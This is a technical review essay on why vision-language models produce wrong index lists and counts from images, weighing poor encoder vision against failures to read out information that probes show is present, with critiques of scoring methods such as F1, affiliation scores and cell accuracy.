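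Precision is a better test than F1 of whether a model used the figure, because random guesses have the same expected precision however long the list is. A model can have a low F1 even if it used the figure. With 36 panels, the expected precision of random guesses is about 8.3%. Gemini-1.5-Pro's precision for triangle waves was 18.7%, so it picked out odd panels more often than chance, while LLaVA-NeXT-8B's was 7.4%.

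Chance levels matter even more for single points. The series in VisualTimeAnomaly have 400 points, 20 of them anomalous. A random list of 20 points would contain one correct point on average, for an expected F1 of 5%, and listing all 400 points would give 9.5%. The 2026 version of *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* reports a best score of 4.09% for finding anomalous points in images.

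The models were probably not guessing at random, though. In a separate comparison in the 2026 version, Gemini had a precision of 11.2%, a recall of 2.2% and an F1 of 3.5% on point anomalies, which suggests that it listed only about four points per series. Four random points would have a precision of 5% and an F1 of 1.7%, so Gemini did about twice as well as chance for a list of that length. But isolation forest, a traditional method that works directly with the numbers, reached an F1 of 62.1%.

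### Affiliation scores

The first version of the paper reports much higher scores for single points because it uses affiliation scores, which give partial credit for near misses. Ordinary precision and recall treat an answer one time step away from an anomaly the same as one 200 steps away. Huet and colleagues introduced affiliation scores in 2022.

The method divides the time axis into zones, so that each moment falls in the zone of its nearest anomaly. It scores each listed point by the probability that a random point in the same zone would lie at least as far from the anomaly. A direct hit scores 1, and a point at the far edge of the zone scores close to 0. Precision is the average of these scores, taken first within each zone that contains a listed point and then across those zones. Recall depends on how close the nearest listed point is to each anomaly, and a zone with no listed points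 scores 0.

Since the method compares each point with a random one, random points score about 0.5 on average. A random list therefore has a precision of about 50%, however rare the anomalies are. If the anomalies are also scattered at random, the list's recall is roughly *k*/(*k* + 2*m*), where *k* is the number of listed points and *m* the number of anomalies.

For 20 anomalies, a random list of 20 points gets a recall of about 33% and an F1 of about 40%, compared with an F1 of 5% under ordinary scoring. Four random points get a recall of about 9% and an F1 of about 15%, compared with an F1 of 1.7% under ordinary scoring.

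The results in the first version look similar to those of short random lists. For isolated spikes and dips in series with 5% of the data removed, seven of the eight models have a precision within eight percentage points of 50%. Recall ranges from 7.7% to 14.1% and F1 from 13.0% to 21.2%. Equally good lists could have an F1 near 17% in the first version and near 4% in the second, so the drop does not show that the models became worse.

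Partial credit is reasonable on a time axis, where an engineer may still find the right event despite a small error. It makes less sense for panel numbers, because a model that answers panel 9 when panel 8 is anomalous has picked a different series.

### What a cell accuracy of zero means

The output limit and the rule for unreadable answers can together produce a misleading score. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini had a cell accuracy of 0.0% on 32 by 32 grids with three colours. They describe this as a collapse towards random guessing, but random guessing would get about 33% of the cells right.

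A complete matrix of wrong guesses would score far above zero. Zhang and colleagues tested each proprietary model on 300 images. Even one readable answer at chance level would have raised GPT-5-mini's average to 0.1%, so the scoring program apparently could not read any of its 300 answers. The score reflects the model's failure to produce a usable matrix and doesn't measure how many cells it could see.

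The output limit is one possible cause. For a 32 by 32 grid, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 4,096 + 640 + 50 = 4,786 tokens, so their cap of 2,048 applies. The matrix has 1,024 numbers, 992 commas within its rows, 31 row breaks and two ends. If each of these takes one token, the answer needs 2,049 tokens without spaces, one more than the cap. With a separate token for each space, it would need more than 3,000.

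Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the cap applied to proprietary models. On the same grids, GPT-5.2 scored 34.1%, Gemini-3-Pro 35.0% and Gemini-3-Flash 38.5%, which suggests that the cap did not apply to all of them. An answer that breaks off early would normally score 0%, so these averages are plausible only if almost all the answers were complete.

GPT-5-mini may have had a different limit, used its token allowance on hidden reasoning, skipped cells with an ellipsis or miscounted the rows. The original answers would show which of these happened. The cap was high enough for the open models, because the largest grid they had to transcribe was 12 by 12, and the formula allows 866 tokens for those 144 numbers.

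### Listing scores and counting scores

Counting is easier to score than listing, so an evaluator might use counts as a substitute. *EC-Bench* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 1,699 questions about 152 videos, each longer than 30 minutes. One question asks for a list of all the flavours on display in an ice cream truck, and another asks for the number of yellow cards in a football match. Most of the 22 models received 128 still frames from each video and a transcript of the audio.

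Models that were better at listing also tended to be better at counting, but the rank correlation between listing F1 and counting accuracy was only 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-5 had the highest listing F1, 30.0%, and ranked third in counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest counting accuracy, 23.7%, but ranked sixth in listing, so choosing a model by its counting score could mean choosing the wrong one for lists.

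The correlation compares models, not individual answers, so it doesn't show how often a correct count goes with a correct list. Some of the listing scores are also inconsistent with each other. F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and recall. Tsuchiya and colleagues report a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.13 for LLaVA-OneVision1.5-8B, which would allow an F1 of about 24% at most, but their main table gives 25.5%. GPT-5's precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.58 would normally mean an F1 near 59%, almost twice the reported 30.0%.

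Calculating F1 from the published precision and recall instead moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from sixth to second place in listing, so some of the disagreement between listing and counting may come from the scoring method. Alghisi and colleagues provide better evidence of the disagreement. In their experiment, a model usually marked the right number of objects and then gave the wrong total.

The lists in EC-Bench are also harder to check than index lists. A program can compare panel numbers exactly, but EC-Bench's lists contain words, so a language model had to judge, for example, whether two descriptions referred to the same item. On a sample of 100 questions, the model's F1 scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with those of human judges.

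When counts are scored by average error, a few wildly high answers can outweigh hundreds of small errors. When Tsuchiya and colleagues told LongLLaVA, an open model, to list the items before counting them, its average error fell from 190 to 52. The share of exactly correct counts barely changed, rising from 7.4% to 7.9%, so the average probably fell mostly because the model gave fewer wildly high answers.

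## The view that the model does not see the items

The simplest explanation for a wrong list is that the image encoder did not capture the items clearly. The language model gets information about the image only through the encoder's visual tokens, so if the encoder loses a small mark or blends it with its neighbour, neither a better prompt nor longer reasoning can recover it. The model can still write a neat list, but the list will be right only by luck.

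If this view is right, lists should get worse as the items become smaller, more crowded or harder to tell apart from their surroundings, and most of the evidence fits that prediction.

### More panels, lower scores

Each panel added to a figure leaves less room for the others. In the first version of *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, Gemini-1.5-Pro's F1 for finding random walks among sine and cosine waves fell from 100 with four panels to 33.2 with 36. The table compares its scores with the number of visual tokens per panel, assuming that the figure fills a 512 by 512 image and that the model compresses patches as Qwen3-VL does. Google has not disclosed Gemini-1.5-Pro's architecture, so the token counts only illustrate the trend.

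| Panels | Visual tokens per panel | F1, random walks | F1, square waves |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 64 | 100 | 98.3 |
| 9 | 28 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| 25 | 10 | 63.8 | 50.3 |
| 36 | 7 | 33.2 | 30.4 |

The researchers blame the lower resolution of each panel and the greater amount of information in the image.

The background also affects performance. In nine-panel figures, Gemini-1.5-Pro's F1 for random walks was 92.5 among smooth waves but only 16.4 among real measurements. Most of those measurements look like random walks, so a person might also struggle with those figures.

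However, adding panels changes more than their size. The correct list tends to get longer, and the model has to number positions in a larger grid. Even the blind strategy of listing every panel scores lower on figures with more panels.

### Splitting a large figure

In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers tested a remedy by splitting a 100-panel figure into five images of 20 panels each. They got an F1 of 59.9, close to the 63.1 they report for 20 panels and well above Gemini-1.5-Pro's 33.2 for 36 panels in one image.

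The result fits this view because, under the table's assumptions, each panel gets fewer than three visual tokens in an image of 100 panels, but about 13 in an image of 20.

But splitting also makes the answer easier to write. Each list is shorter, and the highest valid panel number is 19 instead of 99. A model that saw every panel clearly but tended to lose its place, or to keep counting, would also benefit. The researchers report no score for 100 panels in a single image, so it is unclear how much splitting helped.

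A cleaner test would enlarge the image without changing the panels, the numbering or the correct answer. Other visual tasks have provided evidence of this kind.

### The "blind" tests of 2024

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on seven tasks that people find very easy, such as counting the intersections of two lines or deciding whether two circles overlap. The models were right 58.1% of the time on average, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.8%.

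One task was to count the rows and columns of a grid. With empty grids, the models got both numbers right only 34.4% of the time, and they were often off by one or two. An error like this would make the numbers in an index list wrong, even if the model found the right panels. If a model counts seven columns in the 36-panel figure instead of six, it will number the odd panels 7 × 1 + 2 = 9 and 7 × 3 + 3 = 24 instead of 8 and 21. The list "[9, 24]" looks sensible, but both entries are wrong.

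Putting a word in each cell of an empty grid raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60% to 89%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the models are more familiar with tables that contain text, so poor vision may not be the only reason they do badly on empty grids.

In another task, models had to say which letter of a word a red oval surrounded. They could spell the word, but they often named a letter next to the correct one, and sometimes a character that was not in the word. After the researchers added three spaces between letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made 40 errors. In 13 of them, it merged the oval with the letter, for example by reading an "a" as "@". Blurred vision can therefore produce an item that does not exist, but the "@" at least resembles something in the image, unlike a panel 400 in a 36-panel figure.

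Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in counting overlapping circles rose from 66% to 100% when the researchers moved the circles apart. Image size mostly had little effect, even though the largest images in the line and circle tasks had about nine times as many pixels as the smallest. A larger image can give GPT-4o more tokens to work with, because its detailed mode uses 170 tokens for each 512 by 512 tile. These results support the idea that models confuse neighbouring shapes and count against low resolution as the main cause.

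Longer reasoning did not help either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8% without extended reasoning and 71.6% with it. One would expect this result if the missing information never reached the language model.

Despite the paper's title, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also found evidence that the models were not blind. They trained probes, small models that read a network's internal vectors, on two of the tasks. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time using vectors from two small VLMs, even though the VLMs themselves often answered incorrectly. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a probe could still recover the slant of a textured surface after the model had merged each block of 2 × 2 patches. Both studies used simple images with only one or two things to judge, so small details in a 36-panel figure could still get lost.

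More recently, *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (2026) asked three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1, to classify 210 crystal structures. The models each got 53 to 65 wrong with images and 17 to 44 wrong with the exact geometry as text, an accuracy gain of 10.0 to 19.5 percentage points. Reading the image is therefore still a source of error, but with text the models also made 10 to 24 errors that they had not made with images.

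Newer models can often count the items in a figure correctly. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.2% of counting questions about scientific figures correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 76.1%.

### Changing one visual feature at a time

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, separated the effects of colour, texture and number. They started with 50 images, each showing up to 50 non-overlapping black circles on a white background. They then changed either the shape, colour or texture of the objects or the colour or texture of the background, without moving the objects.

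Four open models had to give the total. The researchers measured the mean relative error over *N* answers:

(1/*N*) × Σ |predicted count − true count| / true count

A model that answers 40 when there are 50 objects has a relative error of 20%. The next table shows how the error grew with the number of objects for two of the models.

| Objects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coloured background | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, textured background | Kimi-VL, coloured background | Kimi-VL, textured background |
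|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 10 | 3.9% | 13.7% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 10–19 | 6.8% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| 20–29 | 15.4% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| 30–39 | 22.6% | 41.1% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| 40–50 | 45.1% | 53.3% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

With 40 to 50 objects on a coloured background, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was off by about 20 objects on average.

The choice of background colour made little difference, but texture could make a large one. When the prompt named the objects' colour, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error was between 13% and 18% for all six background colours. It was 10% for plain green objects and 65% for cross-hatched ones. For Kimi-VL, the same comparison gives 7% and 70%. (The texture results for the fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, may contain a copying mistake. Six of the eight patterns that appear both on objects and on backgrounds have exactly the same error in both places.)

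The models' errors sometimes came from counting the wrong things rather than from missing objects. On a background of bubbles, they counted the bubbles as objects, which they could not have done without seeing them. Dense patterns may well also blur the outlines of objects, as the view predicts.

The wording of the question also mattered. On textured backgrounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an error of 64% when the prompt asked for the number of "distinct objects", but only about 21% when it named the objects' colour. Kimi-VL's error fell from 45% to 10%. The encoders in these models process the image without the question, so the visual tokens were the same for both prompts. The tokens must therefore have contained information about the objects that the models did not use with the "distinct objects" prompt. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got the exact number only 17% of the time, so the tokens may have lacked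 some details.

Sengupta and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly the model draws on each token. They made heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced an answer and measured how much these parts overlapped with the objects. The patterns were similar for images with fewer than 10 objects and images with more than 30, although the errors were much larger in the more crowded images. A shift of attention away from the objects evidently does not explain these larger errors. Poor vision still could, because a model can attend to the right place and get only blurred information from it.

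The researchers then changed the attention weights directly. In one test, they used a separate program to locate the objects, then doubled the weight of the tokens that covered them and halved the weight of the background in the model's last layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the error on textured backgrounds only from 8% to 7% and raised the share of exact answers from 33% to 35%. Doubling the weight of all visual tokens in every layer raised the error to 25%. If the model had good information about the objects but gave it too little weight, the first change should have helped more. But the small gain would also make sense if the model had good information and could not turn it into a number.

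### Why would a model that cannot see count to 997?

LLaVA-NeXT-8B's list from 0 to 997 is the hardest case to explain with this view. A person who could not make out the figure would guess a few panels or decline to answer, and the prompt allowed an empty list. Because the prompt did not give the number of panels, poor vision could explain why the model did not know that the numbers ended at 35, but not why it continued for hundreds of entries.

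One reply is that missing evidence lets habit take over. If the visual tokens *V* do not favour any particular panel, they have almost no effect on the next token *aᵢ*, which then depends only on the question *T* and the list so far:

P(*aᵢ* | *a₁*, …, *aᵢ₋₁*, *V*, *T*) ≈ P(*aᵢ* | *a₁*, …, *aᵢ₋₁*, *T*)

The most likely continuation is then the next number in the pattern. An empty list is only one possible answer, and the model won't necessarily choose it when it has no useful information.

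Models sometimes fall back on a fixed answer. In the circle-counting task, the images looked like the Olympic logo but had five to nine rings. When Gemini-1.5 Pro miscounted an image with more than five rings, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. *VISOR* (2026) tested whether VLMs could judge from a video if a robot had completed its task. In a small preliminary experiment, LLaVA-NeXT and three other open models judged that the robot had succeeded in every video, although it had failed in half of them.

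Sengupta and colleagues found a closer parallel to runaway lists in a Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers. On textured backgrounds with few objects, its answer was readable in 495 of 550 trials. With more than about 10 objects, it was readable in only 275 of 2,200, because the model got stuck in endless reasoning. The researchers blame poor visual grounding, but more objects also give the model more to count in its reasoning, and so more chances to fall into a loop.

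A model can also answer from habit when the items are easy to see. Gemini-1.5 Pro still had trouble with more than six circles after the researchers moved them apart. LLaVA-NeXT-8B got the same scores for all four types of odd panel even in four-panel figures, where a square wave takes up a quarter of the image.

A model that misjudges an image does not always produce a runaway list. A reasoning version of Kimi-VL had an average error of 53% on the crowded images with textured backgrounds, but only 42 of its 2,400 answers were unreadable. It almost always stopped and gave a number, though usually one far from correct. Poor vision may trigger runaway lists in some models, but it is not enough on its own to cause them.

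## The view that the model sees the items but cannot read them out

A model can represent a chart clearly in its vectors and still write a bad list. In the 36-panel figure, the vectors for panels 8 and 21 may differ plainly from the others, but the language model still has to find them, work out their positions in the grid and produce the tokens "8" and "21". This step is the readout, and if it fails, the answer can be as wrong as if the encoder had missed the panels.

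If this view is right, a program that reads the vectors directly should do much better than the model itself. The model's errors should also depend on how it writes the answer, such as the order and length, and not only on how clear the image is.

### Copying a coloured grid

In Grid2Matrix, published in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues test the readout with an image that needs almost no interpretation. The model copies a grid of coloured cells as a matrix of numbers. If white is 0 and red is 1, a top row of white, red, red becomes 0, 1, 1. The image is always 512 pixels wide, so the cells shrink as their number grows. The researchers prompt the model to give only the matrix.

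Exact match is the share of grids that the model copies without error. Cell accuracy is the share of cells that it gets right. With three colours, random guessing would give a cell accuracy of about 33%. The table shows exact match first and cell accuracy second, both in per cent.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 / 99.9 | 0 / 65.6 | 0 / 41.5 | 0 / 33.7 |
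| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 94.3 / 100 | 0 / 64.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.0 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 0 / 87.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 47.3 / 84.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.0 / 98.1 | 0 / 64.8 | 0 / 35.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 / 71.2 | 0 / 40.0 | 0 / 35.0 | – |

GPT-5-mini copied almost every 6 × 6 grid perfectly but made errors on every 9 × 9 grid. The cells of a 9 × 9 grid are still 57 pixels wide, so they were probably large enough to see.

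Cell accuracy makes the weaker results look better than they are because it counts lucky guesses. If a model reads a share *p* of the cells and guesses the rest, its expected cell accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. By this formula, GPT-5-mini read about 48% of the cells on 9 × 9 grids, where its accuracy was 65.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B read about 3% on 12 × 12 grids, where its accuracy was 35.0%.

Some of Qwen's exact-match scores on smaller grids must be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report 0% exact match on 4 × 4 grids but 96.6% cell accuracy. That accuracy means an average of 0.54 wrong cells per grid, so at least 46% of the grids must have been perfect.

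### Errors that come in bunches

Gemini-3-Flash got 99.2% of the cells right on 12 × 12 grids. If its errors were independent of each other, the share of perfect grids would be

0.992¹⁴⁴ ≈ 31%

The actual share of grids without errors was 69.7%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of the grids. Of the 300 grids in the test, 91 contained errors, with an average of 3.8 wrong cells each. If the errors had been independent, that average would have been about 1.7.

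One would expect this if the model sometimes lost its place. After it skips or repeats a cell, the numbers that follow are right only by chance. A third of them would still match, so 3.8 wrong cells correspond to about six misplaced ones, or half a row.

Unreadable answers could also produce bunching, because the scoring program marks all 144 cells in each one as wrong. But at most one answer here can have been unreadable. Two would account for 288 of the roughly 346 wrong cells, leaving too few for the other 89 faulty grids to have one each. Even with one, independent errors would leave only about 51% of the remaining grids perfect. Some colour patterns may also be harder to see, so the bunching supports the idea that the model lost its place without proving it.

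Gemini-3-Pro's result on 20 × 20 grids is more ambiguous. It copied 47.3% of the grids perfectly, yet 15.7% of all cells were wrong. Its errors were spread evenly over the grid, as they would be if a batch of answers had been unreadable. Gemini-3-Flash's higher cell accuracy at this size may therefore be due to the scoring rather than better reading.

### What the encoder still holds

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of the grid a probe could recover from the encoders of the two open models. They left each encoder unchanged and took its 1,024 patch vectors, arranged as a 32 × 32 map. They resized this map to match the grid, so that every cell had one vector, and trained a small network to predict each cell's colour from its vector. They trained the probe on 8,000 grids and tested it on 10,000 others.

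| | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's written answer, 12 × 12 | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| Probe, 20 × 20 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Probe, 32 × 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Probe, 48 × 48 | 72.3% | 98.8% |
| Probe, 64 × 64 | 54.8% | 69.3% |

The probe recovered nearly all the cells of a 32 × 32 grid, which has seven times as many as a 12 × 12 grid. Zhang and colleagues call the gap "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which people with working eyes cannot recognise what they see.

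The probe reads the vectors before the model compresses each 2 × 2 block into one visual token, so the compression might destroy the information. That is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors in Qwen3-VL-8B. In a 6 × 6 grid, every cell has at least four visual tokens that cover only that cell, yet the model got just 71.2% of the cells right.

### Where the errors fall

Zhang and colleagues also mapped the models' accuracy at each position. For both open models, accuracy falls from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write the matrix, then recovers slightly in the last row or rows. The probes' errors instead cluster in weak spots in each encoder, which stay in the same places whatever the size of the grid or the number of colours. If poor vision caused the errors in the written answers, those errors should cluster in the same spots.

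The proprietary models are less consistent. GPT-5-mini does best in the top-left corner, which fits the writing order, and GPT-5.2 has horizontal bands of errors on 20 × 20 grids. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 loses its place when it moves from one row to the next. But Gemini-3-Flash has the most trouble with the top and bottom rows, and a gradual loss of position would not explain errors in the top row.

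Adding colours made the probes less accurate but the written answers more accurate. When the number of colours rose from three to ten, the probe's accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on 48 × 48 grids fell from 72.3% to 54.4%, while the model's own accuracy on 6 × 6 grids rose from 69.6% to 82.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that with few colours, many patches have nearly identical vectors, so the model struggles to pick out the one it needs next, and that more colours give it distinctive patches to find its place by. A chart with 36 panels may cause the same difficulty, since more than 30 of them show similar waves.

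The probes and the models' written answers also differ on white cells. The probes identify these cells most easily, but the models stop reporting them reliably once the grids get large. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to treat white as empty background.

### How cells line up with patches

The encoder does have limits, and they depend on how the cells fit the 16-pixel patches. At 32 × 32, each patch contains exactly one cell. At 48 × 48, each block of 2 × 2 patches contains 3 × 3 cells. The probes do better at both sizes than at slightly larger or smaller ones.

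Cells well inside a patch are the easiest to recover, cells that touch a patch's edge are harder, and cells that cross an edge are the hardest. This explains why the probes do worse at 64 × 64, where four cells fit exactly into each patch, than at 62 × 62 or 65 × 65. In a 64 × 64 grid, every cell touches an edge. The other two grids have some cells that cross edges, but also some that are well inside a patch, and these raise the average.

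These results come from the probes and from very dense grids, so they can't explain why written answers fail at 9 × 9. They matter more for charts with tiny markers, where moving the figure by a few pixels could change which details the encoder keeps.

### The mixed effects of scale

Qwen3-VL's 8B and 32B versions use the same type of encoder, but on 12 × 12 grids the 32B version got 62.4% of the cells right and the 8B version got 35.0%, so most of the gain probably comes from the language model. The 2B and 4B versions have a smaller encoder that preserves dense grids better, with a probe accuracy of 81.6% at 48 × 48, compared with 72.3% for the larger encoder.

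InternVL3.5 shows the reverse. The 38B version has an encoder about 20 times as large as the 14B version's. The probe's accuracy at 64 × 64 rises from 69.3% to 73.3% with the larger encoder, but the accuracy of the written answers on 12 × 12 grids falls from 46.2% to 39.6%. A better encoder evidently does not help if the language model cannot use its output.

### Reading points off a scatter plot

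A coloured grid is a long way from a chart. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same fault in scatter plots. Their test, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about 768 plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. Each point has its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red star, and lies at whole-number coordinates. The model has to do one of five things:

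- count the points
- give the position of one point
- calculate the distance between two points
- find the point with the highest or lowest value on an axis
- find the average position of all the points

The detailed study covered three open models: LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. All three counted a single point correctly every time and never counted 16 correctly. When asked to list the coordinates of every point, LLaMA-3.2 fell from 91% accuracy on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA-OneVision peaked at 60% with two points and also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed close to 100%.

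Tartaglini and colleagues tested which vectors carried the answer by running a model on two nearly identical plots with the same question. In the run on the second plot, they replaced the vectors for the patches containing points with the matching vectors from the first. If the answer changed to the one for the first plot, those vectors carried the information that the model used.

Swapping the point patches alone always worked before the encoder's first layer of attention, but only because a swap at that stage is the same as replacing part of the picture. In deeper layers it worked less often, and swapping all the patches worked better than swapping only the points or only the background. By then, the encoder has spread information about the points over much of the image, and the language model has to gather it from many vectors.

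The swaps show where the information is. To find where it gets lost, Tartaglini and colleagues rely on two other results. First, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on the five tasks when the correct coordinates were put into the text, so the models could usually reason with good coordinates when given them. Second, linear probes recovered the position of every point from the encoders with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate in the language models' layers. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main fault lies in the handoff from the encoder to the language model.

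The probe scores are not fully comparable, because the encoder probes use the vectors of all the image patches, while the language-model probes use only the vectors of the words in the prompt. A lower score for the language-model probes shows that information about the positions had not fully reached those words, but it may still have been present in the visual tokens. The differences between the models do fit the conclusion. InternVL3, which lists coordinates best, also keeps relatively high probe accuracy in its language layers, whereas LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy drops sharply.

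Correct coordinates helped with some tasks, but they made the answers worse when Tartaglini and colleagues asked the models to judge overall patterns, for example by finding an outlier, on plots with 16 to 128 points. A long list of numbers is apparently a poor substitute for the picture when the task is to notice what stands out, as it is in the 36-panel figure.

Further training on 100,000 examples raised InternVL3's counting accuracy from 63.9% to 100%. But the training changed the whole model, including the encoder, so we can't tell from the gain which part had caused the errors.

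### Recognition, numerosity and articulation

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide counting into three steps. Recognition is telling the objects apart, numerosity is sensing how many there are, and articulation is producing the right number as text. They trained a small model from scratch to control what it learned at each step.

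The model learned to count up to 99 letters in a text, but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. It then counted up to 49 stones perfectly and got every larger number wrong, even though it could write "75".

To test recognition, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to decide from each visual token whether it showed a black stone, using boards with at most 49. They then added up its decisions:

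*N_H* = Σ *f*(*zᵢ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the vector for position *i*, and *f* is 1 if the probe finds a black stone and 0 otherwise. The sum matched the true number up to 120 stones, so recognition was not the problem.

To test numerosity, they asked the model whether a board and a text contained equal numbers of stones and letters. It was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining explanation was articulation, or naming the number. When the model had to name a number above 49, it mostly answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer.

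Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy dropped sharply beyond five stones and approached zero by 15, but the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 on average. Information about the stones remained readable with more than 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model, and that accuracy declined only mildly in later layers.

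The phrase "hidden number", their term for *N_H*, slightly overstates the result, because the probe finds the stones but the researchers' program adds them up. The result is more relevant to index lists, though, because the probe identifies individual stones. A 6 × 6 board has as many positions as the 36-panel figure has panels, and the probe's decisions together form an index list of the black stones. The vectors contained the information the model would need to write that list. However, a stone that exactly fills one visual token is much easier to recognise than a sawtooth wave.

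Pang and colleagues also argue that more training data alone will not solve the problem because current models process visual and written quantities separately. Their evidence comes mainly from the small model, and the only full-sized model they tested was Qwen3-VL-32B. On FUGU's simpler plots, GPT-5 already counted correctly 99.2% of the time.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* reports a related result for images with one to nine objects. The researchers trained separate probes to predict the true count, the model's answer and whether that answer was wrong. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer. The probes for these two numbers also relied on largely different directions in the vectors, as if the model stored the true count separately from the number it answered with.

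### Can the model use what a probe finds?

Most of this evidence comes from probes, which get help that the models do not. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on 8,000 labelled grids, while the models received no examples. Their program also matched each vector to its cell, so the probe did not have to track which cell it was reading, a task the models seem to have trouble with. A trained network could also read the colours from the raw pixels, but that would not make the pixels useful to a language model. A probe may extract information that the model never had in a usable form.

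This objection is older than the studies of VLMs. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) cites a 2022 warning by Belinkov that probing results may reflect the probe's design, and that they show correlation, not cause. Tartaglini and colleagues concede in a footnote that their probes may use features the model ignores.

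A probe can also score well without learning the intended task. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify properties such as the colour of node A in a diagram. In early trials, some probes scored almost perfectly by detecting whatever colour was in the patch, regardless of whether it belonged to node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams that had no node A.

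A control task helps detect a probe that is learning the task by itself, because only such a probe should do well on it. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports low control scores for probes on LLaVA-NeXT, including probes for counting. This makes it less likely that the probes succeeded only through their own learning, but it does not show that the model could use the information they found.

Interventions test this more directly. Yoshida and colleagues took the vectors from which a probe could read a property and replaced them with an average vector. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the shape of a node fell by up to 55.7 percentage points more than when they replaced randomly chosen vectors, so the model must have been using the vectors the probe could read. Pang and colleagues hid up to four stones from their small model in a similar way, and its count almost always fell by exactly the number hidden.

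Both experiments work only where the model already gives good answers. Qwen3-VL-8B judged arrow direction correctly 53.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so removing the relevant vectors could hardly make it worse. Pang and colleagues hid stones only on boards with fewer than 50 stones, which the model could count. Neither experiment shows that a model can use the information in the cases where it fails.

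*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* describes an attempt to correct InternVL2-1B's wrong answers by shifting a vector inside the model away from its answer and towards the true count. This raised accuracy on one set of images from about 27% to 46%, while shifts in random directions did not help. The researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction, so although the experiment shows that the model responds to such a signal, it does not show that the model already had a usable one.

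Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to the objection in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*. They retrained only the output layer, which converts the model's final vector into probabilities for the next token. This raised counting accuracy by up to 21% on test images that combined familiar shapes and colours in new ways, such as red stars when the training images had shown only white stars and red plus signs. Since the rest of the model was unchanged, the final vector must already have contained better information about the count than the model's answers showed.

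A retrained output layer is a probe, but it reads only the vector from which the model predicts its next token. By that point, the model itself has gathered the information from across the image, without an outside program to match vectors to objects. However, the experiment only covered counts of up to nine, and a long index list requires many correct readouts in a row.

*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well frontier models count objects in 1,586 photographs that contained decoys. The models scored below 50%, but a hint in the prompt about how to count raised their accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 percentage points without any training. The hint did not change the photographs, so part of the failure was not visual. However, the hint may have corrected a misunderstanding of the question rather than a faulty readout.

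A gap between a probe's result and a model's answer can also arise simply because the model favours certain answers regardless of the input, as *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out. If correcting for that preference closes the gap, there is no need to assume a deeper failure. This might partly explain the gap in Pang and colleagues' small model, which tends to answer 49.

### From counts to index lists

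To produce a correct index list, a model must identify which items belong in it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested this in four open models, using probes that read the models' vectors just before they began to write. With eight candidate items, the probes scored between 0.685 and 0.729 at identifying which ones belonged in the solution, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were much higher with four candidates and fell as the number grew.

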